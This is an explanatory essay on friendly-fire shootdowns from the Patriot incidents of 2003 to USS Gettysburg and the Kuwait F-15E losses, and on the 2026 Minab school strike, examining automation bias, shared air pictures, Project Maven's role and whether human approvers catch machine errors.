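A commander can therefore use the 18 percent figure to see how often Patriot engagements in this war targeted friendly aircraft. A pilot would care more about the risk per flight, which was two in 41,000, or about one in 20,500. The 18 percent is also based on so few cases that one fewer shootdown would have made it 10 percent. In a war with hundreds of incoming missiles, the same number of mistakes would be a much smaller percentage, but pilots would be no safer.

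### Crews trained to trust the system

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team studied the investigation reports, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

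They traced the problem to decisions made years earlier. Engineers had automated one task after another without working out what work this left for the crew or whether people could do it. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified targets, but developers didn't fully fix the fault and trainers didn't teach crews about it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors and never tested that assumption. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army gave crews less training and put less experienced people in key positions.

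Operators became supervisors of a machine they had learned not to question, and their training consisted largely of what an Army board of inquiry called "rote drills". Hawley calls the result automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it fails to report. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished paper in 1992, 11 years before the shootdowns.

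Blind trust in the system only partly explains the F/A-18 case. Riggs saw crews in that battalion struggle with false missile tracks for weeks before the invasion. Once, a Raytheon employee burst in shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers said they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18. The crews therefore had good reason to doubt their screens. According to the sources, they fired on 2 April because the track looked unlike the false ones they knew. The next day, the battery's crew saw fifteen missile tracks at once and held fire. Lack of time and misleading agreement between batteries probably mattered as much as blind trust.

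The Defense Science Board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". It counted eight certain interceptions and one probable one, and no Iraqi ballistic missile harmed coalition forces. Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives. This doesn't contradict Hawley, who accepts that ballistic missiles leave too little time for people to manage each step by hand. But the board's verdict covers only actual missiles, so it doesn't show that the Army needed to act as quickly against a supposed anti-radiation missile when many friendly aircraft were flying.

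### What changed, and who was disciplined

After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since approval would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after the change. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

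The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army revised the software and added a coordination centre at battalion level. In 2006 tests of these changes, Hawley's team found that fratricides, and conditions likely to cause them, were still "all-too-frequent". By 2017, trainers were teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, but courses weren't much longer, and soldiers still moved on before becoming experts.

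A later Army manual, which Brookings cites, allows crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, but they still typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. This rule would not by itself have saved either aircraft in 2003, because Patriot had classified one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In Britain, the RAF commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off.

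Nobody appears to have been punished for the shootdowns. Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that no one faced charges or discipline. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for failing to stop the missiles in flight, which he thought unfair because the director had acted as the Army had trained him to. Central Command announced in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted". White's widow sued Raytheon, but the judge dismissed the case in 2008 because the company could not defend itself without revealing state secrets.

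## What goes wrong when crews rely on a shared picture of the air?

The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had no direct link to its headquarters. Connecting every crew would fix that, but it wouldn't prevent all such mistakes. Warships and surveillance aircraft were sending each other their tracks long before 2003, so every crew saw roughly the same map of the sky. Crews with such a map have still shot down friendly and civilian aircraft, even when someone else on the network had identified the aircraft correctly.

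### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with civilian airlines. The Airbus climbed along its usual route towards Dubai. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

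Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system that combines a powerful radar with computers that track targets and guide missiles. Aegis recorded its own data, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, could compare the tapes with what the crew remembered. His *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the aircraft had climbed the whole time and that its transponder had sent only a civilian code. Yet crew members had reported that it was descending and gaining speed.

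The IFF confusion came first, when an operator reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The tapes showed no such reply from the airliner. Most likely, the operator aimed the IFF query at the place where the aircraft had first appeared, near the airfield, and left it there for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground could then have answered, and the operator would have attached its reply to the wrong track.

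Something similar may have happened with the altitude. Vincennes had given the airliner the track number 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had given it 4131. Once the network matched both numbers to one aircraft, it kept 4131, and 4474 was reassigned to an American naval aircraft far away, which was descending. In a 2001 paper on data quality, Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma think this could explain the false reports, since anyone who asked about 4474 would have received accurate figures for the naval aircraft instead of the airliner.

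Fogarty put more weight on psychology. He believed that once the crew had heard "F-14", some of them unconsciously distorted later information to fit an attack, which his report called "scenario fulfillment". The two explanations are compatible, and it is unclear from the evidence how much each contributed. The display made either error harder to notice. The large screens showed an aircraft's course and speed but not its altitude, which operators had to read as a number on a small separate screen. To see whether the aircraft was climbing, they had to remember the previous number and compare it with the new one.

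Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, while also directing a gun battle. His ship sent warnings on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive and on a civilian one that its pilots didn't answer. On Sides, Commander David Carlson could see that the aircraft was climbing and did not consider it a threat. He later wrote that he had wondered aloud at the decision to shoot but had not pressed for a second identification.

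The computer on Vincennes was right about the altitude and the crew was wrong, but the system's designers had also let it reuse track numbers within minutes and left altitude off the main display. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Army taught crews to question the computer, yet the Vincennes crew would probably have held fire if it had believed the computer's altitude readings. Crews need to know which of a system's outputs to doubt, and they can't learn that from a general habit of trust or distrust.

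The Pentagon did not discipline anyone. Rogers stayed in command until 1989 and later received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, for his service as the ship's captain.

### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. An AWACS radar aircraft was there to control the airspace, and its crew had spoken to the helicopter crews that morning. The weather was clear and no battle was going on.

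Each group knew something that would have prevented the shootdown. One AWACS controller had tracked the helicopters into the zone and labelled them as friendly. But the radar lost them when they landed and again when they flew between mountains, and the crew let the label lapse. When the fighters reported a contact, another controller answered that his screen was clear. A few minutes later he confirmed that he saw something there, but nobody on the AWACS told the pilots that friendly helicopters were in the area.

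The fighter pilots queried the helicopters' IFF in two modes. In one, the helicopters were sending the code for flights in Turkey because nobody had told their crews to change it at the border. In the other, the lead pilot got a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing, and investigators never fully established why. The helicopters were also on a different radio frequency, so their crews couldn't hear the fighters discussing them.

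The pilots then flew past the helicopters to identify them by sight. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, a Soviet type that Iraq flew. Black Hawks with large external fuel tanks can resemble Hinds from above and behind, and he passed them at several hundred miles an hour. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "Tally two", which means only that he saw two aircraft, but the lead pilot took it as agreement. As with the two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile, the second report did not independently confirm the first.

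Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, wrote the best-known explanation, *Friendly Fire* (2000). He asked how so many competent people could have departed from the rules without anyone noticing. His answer was *practical drift*, in which what people do slowly moves away from the written procedures.

Drift begins with a plan that coordinates everyone. When the operation in northern Iraq started in 1991, planners wrote detailed rules for a dangerous situation in which the units might depend heavily on each other. Over the next three quiet years, each unit adjusted the rules in ways that made sense for its own work. Helicopter crews, for example, had to respond to changing requests from people on the ground, so commanders let them enter the edge of the zone before the fighters had swept it for enemies. The crews also stayed on the radio frequency they had used on the way in.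 Most days, fighters and helicopters had little to do with each other, so these habits caused no trouble and nobody had a reason to correct them.

The danger comes when the units do depend on each other, because each then acts on its own local habits while assuming the others still follow the original plan. The F-15 pilots believed no friendly aircraft could have entered the zone before them, because the rules prohibited it. The helicopter crews believed the AWACS was watching over them, and each AWACS controller had reason to think a colleague was responsible for the helicopters.

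Snook's account explains why telling everyone to follow the rules is a weak remedy, since departing from them let the units do their daily work. It is less useful as a warning, because any large organisation that has run for three years will have drifted from its rules somewhere, usually without harm, and his theory doesn't predict which departures will kill someone. It does suggest looking at the habits of one unit that another unknowingly relies on. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found a chain of failures in its review. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) summarises these as failures of command, communication, coordination and identification.

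The Air Force charged the wingman and five officers from the AWACS. It dropped the charges against the wingman after a hearing, and only one AWACS officer, Captain Jim Wang, went to trial. A court-martial acquitted him in June 1995. That August, General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, decided the earlier penalties had been too light. He barred both pilots and three AWACS officers from flying or control duties for at least three years.

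### USS Gettysburg

Thirty years later the Navy had far better means of sharing information, but most of them were unreliable when USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet on 22 December 2024, local time. The Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser, was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. The jet, an F/A-18 Super Hornet from the Truman, was coming in to land at night. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025.

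The ship's crew had several independent ways to recognise a friend. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times describe the investigators' findings about each of them:

| Source of information | What it should provide | Its condition |
|---|---|---|
| Link 16 | A data link that passes tracks and positions between ships and aircraft | Degraded for weeks, and down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. |
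| IFF | Coded replies from friendly aircraft | Intermittent faults, including out-of-date replies and missing encrypted ones |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) | A network that pools radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into one track | IFF replies sometimes failed to match up with its tracks |
| The ship's main radar | Gettysburg's own view of the sky | Coverage reduced while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots |
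| E-2D Hawkeye | A radar aircraft's view from above | Radar problems |

(Times here are Greenwich time, three hours behind the Red Sea.)

Friendly aircraft use Link 16 to identify themselves. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog post written before the Navy released its report, explains that each aircraft automatically sends its position and identity, without the crew having to say anything. CEC works at an earlier stage, sharing the radar measurements from which tracks are made so that several ships can follow an object that one ship's radar detects poorly. But a precise track doesn't establish whose aircraft it is. If the IFF reply doesn't attach to the track, the crew can know exactly where an object is and still misidentify it.

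American forces had struck the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, at around 5 p.m. that evening. Gettysburg hadn't helped plan the strikes. Investigators found that the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group, which it had rejoined in the Red Sea three days earlier. The plan for defending the ships hadn't received full approval or reached every unit.

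The Houthis answered with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Americans expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, was surprised by the change and called his superiors to object. As the jets came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed, though several were still in the air. The two Super Hornets that the ship would fire on appeared on the network as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

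An "unknown" label means that nobody has identified the object. On a quiet night, a crew would probably have tried to find out more. But this crew had been under missile attack, thought that no friendly aircraft were still in the air, and saw something flying towards the carrier. They decided that the first Super Hornet, which had been refuelling other jets, was a Houthi cruise missile.

Link 16's continuing faults, together with what the crew believed about them, probably mattered more than its three-hour outage. The link had been back for more than two hours when the ship fired at 11:25 p.m. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. The watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, didn't know that the IFF was failing, because nobody had properly passed the earlier faults up the chain of command.

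A missing reply was therefore weak evidence about the aircraft. Much of the fault lay in the ship's own equipment, which other people on board had seen fail repeatedly, whereas the Patriot crew couldn't have seen the fault in the transponder of the Tornado they shot down.

Within about a minute, Gettysburg fired a second missile at another Super Hornet, which had just refuelled from the first jet. The second jet's crew had watched the first explode. They switched on their afterburners to outrun the missile and were about to eject when its motor burned out. The missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them and fell into the sea. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire.

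Several people tried to correct the mistake. The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." TWZ reports that people on the cruiser ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain, who was supervising the fight, went almost five minutes without ordering the crew to hold or cease fire. Only an almost immediate order could have protected the second jet, which survived by luck. For the remaining minutes, the third jet's safety depended on the cruiser's crew deciding for themselves not to shoot.

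The investigators held Hodges responsible. They found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that he should have understood and reduced the risks from faulty equipment and a poorly practised crew. They also wrote that he had "low situational awareness", that his team couldn't help him recover it, and that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. They concluded that the shootdown "could have been prevented by action at multiple levels". These findings are compatible because the information that would have identified the jets was spread across the strike group, but Hodges, as captain, was responsible for knowing that his own picture was poor.

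The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from bad equipment and limited proficiency, and that a proper assessment would have led people to ask more questions. A Navy officer told reporters that problems exchanging IFF data affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives.

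The official summary gives the narrower impression that better sailors would have been enough. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, "forceful backup" (people speaking up when they see a mistake) and cohesion. It doesn't mention Link 16, IFF or CEC. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) likewise led with the failings of crews and commanders. An alert crew might have been enough, since it could have noticed the faults and waited, but the same software would have remained on the other ships.

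Most of what happened to the people involved is secret. Hodges left command in January 2025. TWZ and Air Force Times write that he was "relieved", a word the Navy also uses for routine handovers. Station HYPO says he left in an ordinary change of command and was not dismissed. The Navy says it took "accountability actions" across all the operators involved, but it removed names and penalties from the published report. Some of the aircrew had already shared their accounts with squadron mates, and a third party posted them online. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be answering for the shootdown or preventing another one.

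### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. The same day, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from US Central Command (CENTCOM), said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. The phrase could cover fighters as well as ground-based missile batteries, such as Kuwait's Patriots, but many people took it to mean a battery.

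On 5 March New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) connected the losses with the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over autonomous weapons. It reported a "general consensus" that a Kuwaiti Patriot was to blame, which was a reasonable suspicion after 2003. The article acknowledged that the cause might be human error and that the public might never find out. But its headline still presented the incident as a warning about AI, and by then the evidence was starting to point to a different explanation.

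Two days earlier, sources had told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal account in which an American official said that a single Kuwaiti pilot had fired three missiles, one at each jet. Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had just killed six American soldiers at a port in the country.

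Video footage supports the idea that a fighter shot the jets down. In one video, an F-15E falls with its tail badly damaged, as if a small heat-seeking missile had hit it from behind. Another seems to show an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes the footage as probably genuine but unconfirmed. If it is genuine, the Kuwaiti pilot was close enough to see the aircraft, which makes the mistake harder to understand, though the pilots who shot down the Black Hawks had also looked before they fired. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot towards the jets, leading him to see what he expected, but the former pilot thought even this was barely plausible. An accidental launch might explain one loss but not three.

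Later reports repeated the fighter theory more confidently than the evidence justified. In May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated as fact that a Kuwaiti Hornet had shot down all three F-15Es, in an article about a count by Congress's research service. But the latest version of that count, in Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, records only that CENTCOM reported three F-15Es "destroyed by friendly fire over Kuwait", and doesn't identify who shot them down.

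In June, three men whom Iranian state television presented as pilots said they had bombed an American camp in Kuwait from two low-flying F-5 jets, and that the resulting confusion led a Kuwaiti fighter to shoot down the F-15Es. Iran has an interest in claiming credit. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reported the claim but noted that the story of a single Kuwaiti fighter was still uncorroborated. In late September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026), a Brazilian aviation report, described the investigation as open and the misidentification as not fully explained.

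On this evidence, a Kuwaiti F/A-18 very probably shot down at least one of the jets. One pilot likely shot down all three, but the evidence for this comes mainly from unnamed sources. The public doesn't know why it happened, whether the F-15Es' transponders were on, whether the pilot queried them, or what a controller told him. Press reports up to early December mention no disciplinary action.

These gaps matter because each explanation needs a different fix. If a Patriot fired automatically, Kuwait might have needed to restrict that mode. If a pilot misread what he saw, he needed better training in recognising aircraft. If a controller passed him a false "hostile" label, the fault was in the shared picture, and another pilot might have done the same. The Patriot probably never fired, so anyone who settled on that explanation in the first week would probably have started with the wrong fix.

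The newest case calls for the same caution. On 4 December 2026 the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz, and CENTCOM, in a preliminary assessment, blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It isn't clear whether anything hit the jet (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Abraham reports that the Pentagon now intends to use "Incorrect Targeting" in place of "friendly fire". The new term doesn't explain the cause any better, since a pilot, a controller or a faulty data link could each have produced the incorrect target.

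## How did a school in Minab pass through the checks in 2026?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile very probably hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The mistake at Minab had been in American files for about ten years, and several people had a chance to correct it, whereas crews in the shootdowns had only seconds or minutes to notice a mistake.

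The United States has not formally accepted responsibility or published its investigation. Outsiders can check satellite pictures of the site, but they depend mostly on Bloomberg and CNN for what happened inside the military. Both cite people familiar with the unpublished findings. Other outlets and members of Congress have repeated these reports, so their agreement adds little evidence.

### The strike and its victims

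The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force answering to Iran's supreme leader. Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reconstructs the morning from satellite images, videos and information from people with contacts in the city. School staff began calling parents to collect their children at about 10 a.m., 15 minutes after the first strikes on Iran. A satellite image from 10:23 shows the school and the compound undamaged. Iranian officials said the strike happened at 10:45, when children from outlying villages were still waiting. The western half of the school building collapsed. The attack also damaged or destroyed at least 12 structures in the compound, the nearest about 74 metres from the school.

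In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It rejected the explanation that a missile aimed at the compound had strayed. If the mission is right, the weapon worked and the error was in the target list. A preliminary American finding, which the New York Times reported in March, also points to the target list. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), the finding was that Central Command fired at coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) database that still listed the school as part of the base.

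The number of missiles is less certain. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a Substack summary of Bloomberg's September investigation, gives it as two. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026), an AP reconstruction from July, treats it as unknown.

Reports of the death toll also vary. Iranian authorities said publicly in March that 168 people had died. Some accounts, including RIA Novosti's *Хегсет* (2026), which quotes Iran's government spokesperson, instead give 168 children and 14 adults. The 168 is probably the total death toll misreported as the number of children, because Iran's own breakdowns list far fewer children. By May, Iranian state media reported 155 dead, including 73 boys, 47 girls and 26 teachers, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The Minab prosecutor's final count of 156 includes an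 unborn child. Reuters has cited Iranian officials as saying that more than 175 people died.

*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, from Airwars, gives the best-supported death count because Airwars researchers identified 157 victims by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. They estimate that 157 to 168 people were killed and 95 to 111 injured.

### An entry that nobody corrected

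The military listing was once correct. A 2013 satellite image shows the building inside the base's perimeter, and a representative of Iranian teachers' unions told Amnesty that it used to be the base's command headquarters. By October 2016, new walls separated it from the base, and it had three gated entrances of its own. Images from 2017 and 2018 show painted walls and grounds like those of other schools in the area. Amnesty couldn't establish when the building became a school, but by 2018 a careful analyst could have seen that it probably had. An image from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, shows people in front of it.

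A routine review of the database should have caught the change. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) dates the compound's entry to well over ten years ago, and nobody had updated it.

In 2019 an analyst noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but did so in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Reviewers looked at the site several more times in later years and still didn't update the database entry. These details come from press reports that 25 Democratic senators repeated in a letter to the Pentagon, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). A source also told CNN that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes, which may refer to the analyst's note or to another missed chance to correct the entry.

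The important fact was somewhere the approver was unlikely to see it, like the analyst's note about the roof in the drilling-rig example. It isn't publicly known whether the analyst at Minab realised that the two systems were separate. An analyst who didn't realise this would have had good reason to think the correction had been made.

The later reviews are harder to understand because the reviewers were under no obvious time pressure. They may have been studying the base and ignored the building beside it, or may have lacked the authority to change the entry.

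### The last days before the war

The compound was a deliberate target, chosen in advance. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes the usual safeguards for such targets, based on interviews with former military leaders. Military lawyers review the target list, and human reviewers check the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The former leaders were describing the normal procedure, not something they had seen at Minab. A reviewer who followed that procedure using a recent image of the compound should have seen the playground.

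The Pentagon's target-development software also warned users to verify old intelligence again. The CNN reporter Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school.

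Commanders would have learned from such an alert that the intelligence was old, but not that the building was a school. CNN's sources described severely out-of-date intelligence about targets in Iran generally, so the same alert probably appeared on many entries. If commanders had stopped for every alert, they might have had far fewer targets on the first day. They could still have postponed strikes in built-up areas where the intelligence was old. The buildings at Minab would have been there a week later, though the missiles or crews inside might have been moved.

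Specialists in civilian harm could have asked who lived, worked or studied around the site, but Hegseth had ordered deep cuts to their offices. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, the Pentagon lost about 90 percent of this staff, leaving fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Ten people couldn't have studied every target closely either, but they could have started with those near civilian buildings.

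The first 24 hours had more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared many of them beforehand, so they had more time than that to check each one. But Bloomberg reports that an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February and left much less time to finalise targets than in past wars. If a basic second look takes an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take about 42 analysts working 12-hour shifts for two days. Central Command could perhaps have found that many analysts if its leaders had thought the work important enough.

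The senators objected to haste as an excuse because the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Both accounts could be right if planners knew a war was likely but learned only late how many targets they would need on the first day.

Maven had helped reduce the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg reports that some Central Command personnel also expected it to flag the old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

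Palantir's reply is compatible with what the staff expected. The company may never have promised to check the data, while users reasonably assumed that a program combining so many sources would flag disagreements between them. The crew of Gettysburg had made a similar assumption about their IFF equipment. It is less clear how the staff's expectation fits with the alerts that commanders bypassed. The alerts may have appeared in a different program, or the staff may have expected Maven to show something more specific than the age of the intelligence.

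### What AI contributed

In March, Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played a role. Semafor's sources blamed humans, not AI, which they said the military used mostly for unknown or moving targets. Six months later, Erfan's headline said the Pentagon blamed AI, but the article lists reliance on AI as one of three failures, alongside outdated intelligence and the staff cuts.

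Most of the sequence didn't require AI. Someone had entered the compound in the database before Project Maven began in 2017. The 2019 remark didn't get through because two systems weren't connected. Commanders decided to bypass the alerts, and Hegseth decided to cut the staff. A staff with the same database and no AI could have sent a missile to the same coordinates. American forces had also made deadly targeting mistakes long before they had such software. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) notes that they mistakenly bombed a shelter in Iraq in 1991, killing more than 400 civilians.

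AI probably mattered more by making the attack larger. If CSIS is right that Maven allowed ten times as many strikes in a day, commanders without it would have had to choose far fewer targets. The compound might not have been among them, and if it had been, the staff would have had more time to check it.

People may also have checked less carefully because they thought Maven was checking for them. This is plausible, but nobody has publicly shown that anyone skipped a check of Minab for that reason. Reviewers in earlier years had more time and apparently still let the mistake through, which weakens this explanation. On the available evidence, AI made it more likely that an existing error would lead to a strike, but it didn't create the error.

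### The changes to Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also added more publicly available information about civilian activity near targets and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

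Palantir said the new checking feature would catch inaccuracies "that human review missed". Erfan infers from this that the company was fixing the gap that contributed to the strike. It probably was, but that doesn't mean Palantir had been responsible for providing the safeguard earlier. The Pentagon could probably have asked for the feature before the war, since Palantir had it working within seven months.

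Maven still can't correct the military's main intelligence databases. If it flags a school and nobody changes the entry, the warning could be lost, as the analyst's 2019 remark was. A commander in a hurry could also bypass the warning, as commanders reportedly bypassed the earlier alerts.

### An investigation without a published result

The military learned quickly that it was probably responsible. Within a week, Cohen's sources say, it had finished the first two stages of its damage assessment, which establish basic facts such as whether a strike hit the intended target. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out more fully what happened. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July, and the sources said this was unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike.

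An American official told Cohen that a separate investigation, led by someone outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two couldn't run at the same time. One of the other sources disagreed. The sources also suggested a political motive. About a year earlier, a third-stage assessment by the DIA had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and Hegseth and the White House were angry with the agency. Its director later lost his job. This would explain why leaders avoided another assessment, but the sources are anonymous and their claims about motives are hard to test.

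The delay may also have made similar mistakes harder to avoid. Investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews, so commanders who were still attacking Iran couldn't learn from them.

The investigator submitted findings in April. On 19 May Admiral Cooper told a House committee that his staff had spent a weekend reviewing 39 reported strikes on schools and health facilities, and that only Minab "correlated with a U.S. strike" (Washington Examiner, *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*, 2026). He agreed to publish an unclassified version of the findings, but said the case was unusually complex because the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base. *US probe into strike on Iran girls' school near conclusion* (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry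 called such statements a "baseless fabrication".

Amnesty's images show that the school had had its own walls and gates for more than nine years. Cooper may be right that the base was active, but the base explains only why American forces were attacking that part of Minab, not why they would aim at the school building, if the UN mission is right that they did.

Trump has been less consistent. In March he blamed Iran. On 24 June he said he had "seen nothing to lead me to believe" the missile was American. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but said he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated. Amnesty had verified a separate video that shows what is very likely a Tomahawk hitting the compound, though it couldn't confirm which weapon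 hit the school.

The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and wrote that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings. In October Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's own report had been almost finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers meant to hold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Hegseth said on 20 October that the investigation was continuing and that he would release the results when the time came. News coverage up to early December mentions no release.

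## Can a person who approves a machine's recommendation catch its mistakes?

Nobody who reviewed or approved the Minab target took the school off the list. Other people have caught a machine's mistake in time. In 2003, for example, Patriot officers examined a supposed missile's flight data and held fire. In experiments, people often follow wrong advice when they have little to check it against, but much less often when they can see the evidence and know how to read it.

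### What an approver needs

Human approval is a useful check only if the approver would sometimes refuse, and for a good reason. To do that, the approver usually needs information that the machine lacks. An analyst who looks at the same picture of a half-hidden drilling rig as the software will probably make the same mistake. A picture from another angle, or a phone call from a farmer nearby, could show what the object is.

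Someone needs time to get that picture or take that call. The approver must also be able to refuse in practice. An officer whose superiors want a thousand targets by morning may be formally allowed to refuse, but have to justify each refusal while never having to justify an approval.

Analysts can also catch mistakes more easily if they know how the software reached its recommendation. Analysts who see only a score of 0.81 don't know what to doubt, but if they have seen the software confuse launchers with other long vehicles, they will look closely at the shape of a reported launcher.

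### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers usually study this by asking people a question, giving them advice that may be wrong, and seeing whether they change their answers. In all the experiments described here, the advice came from a script or a fixed formula rather than a current AI model.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants played a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

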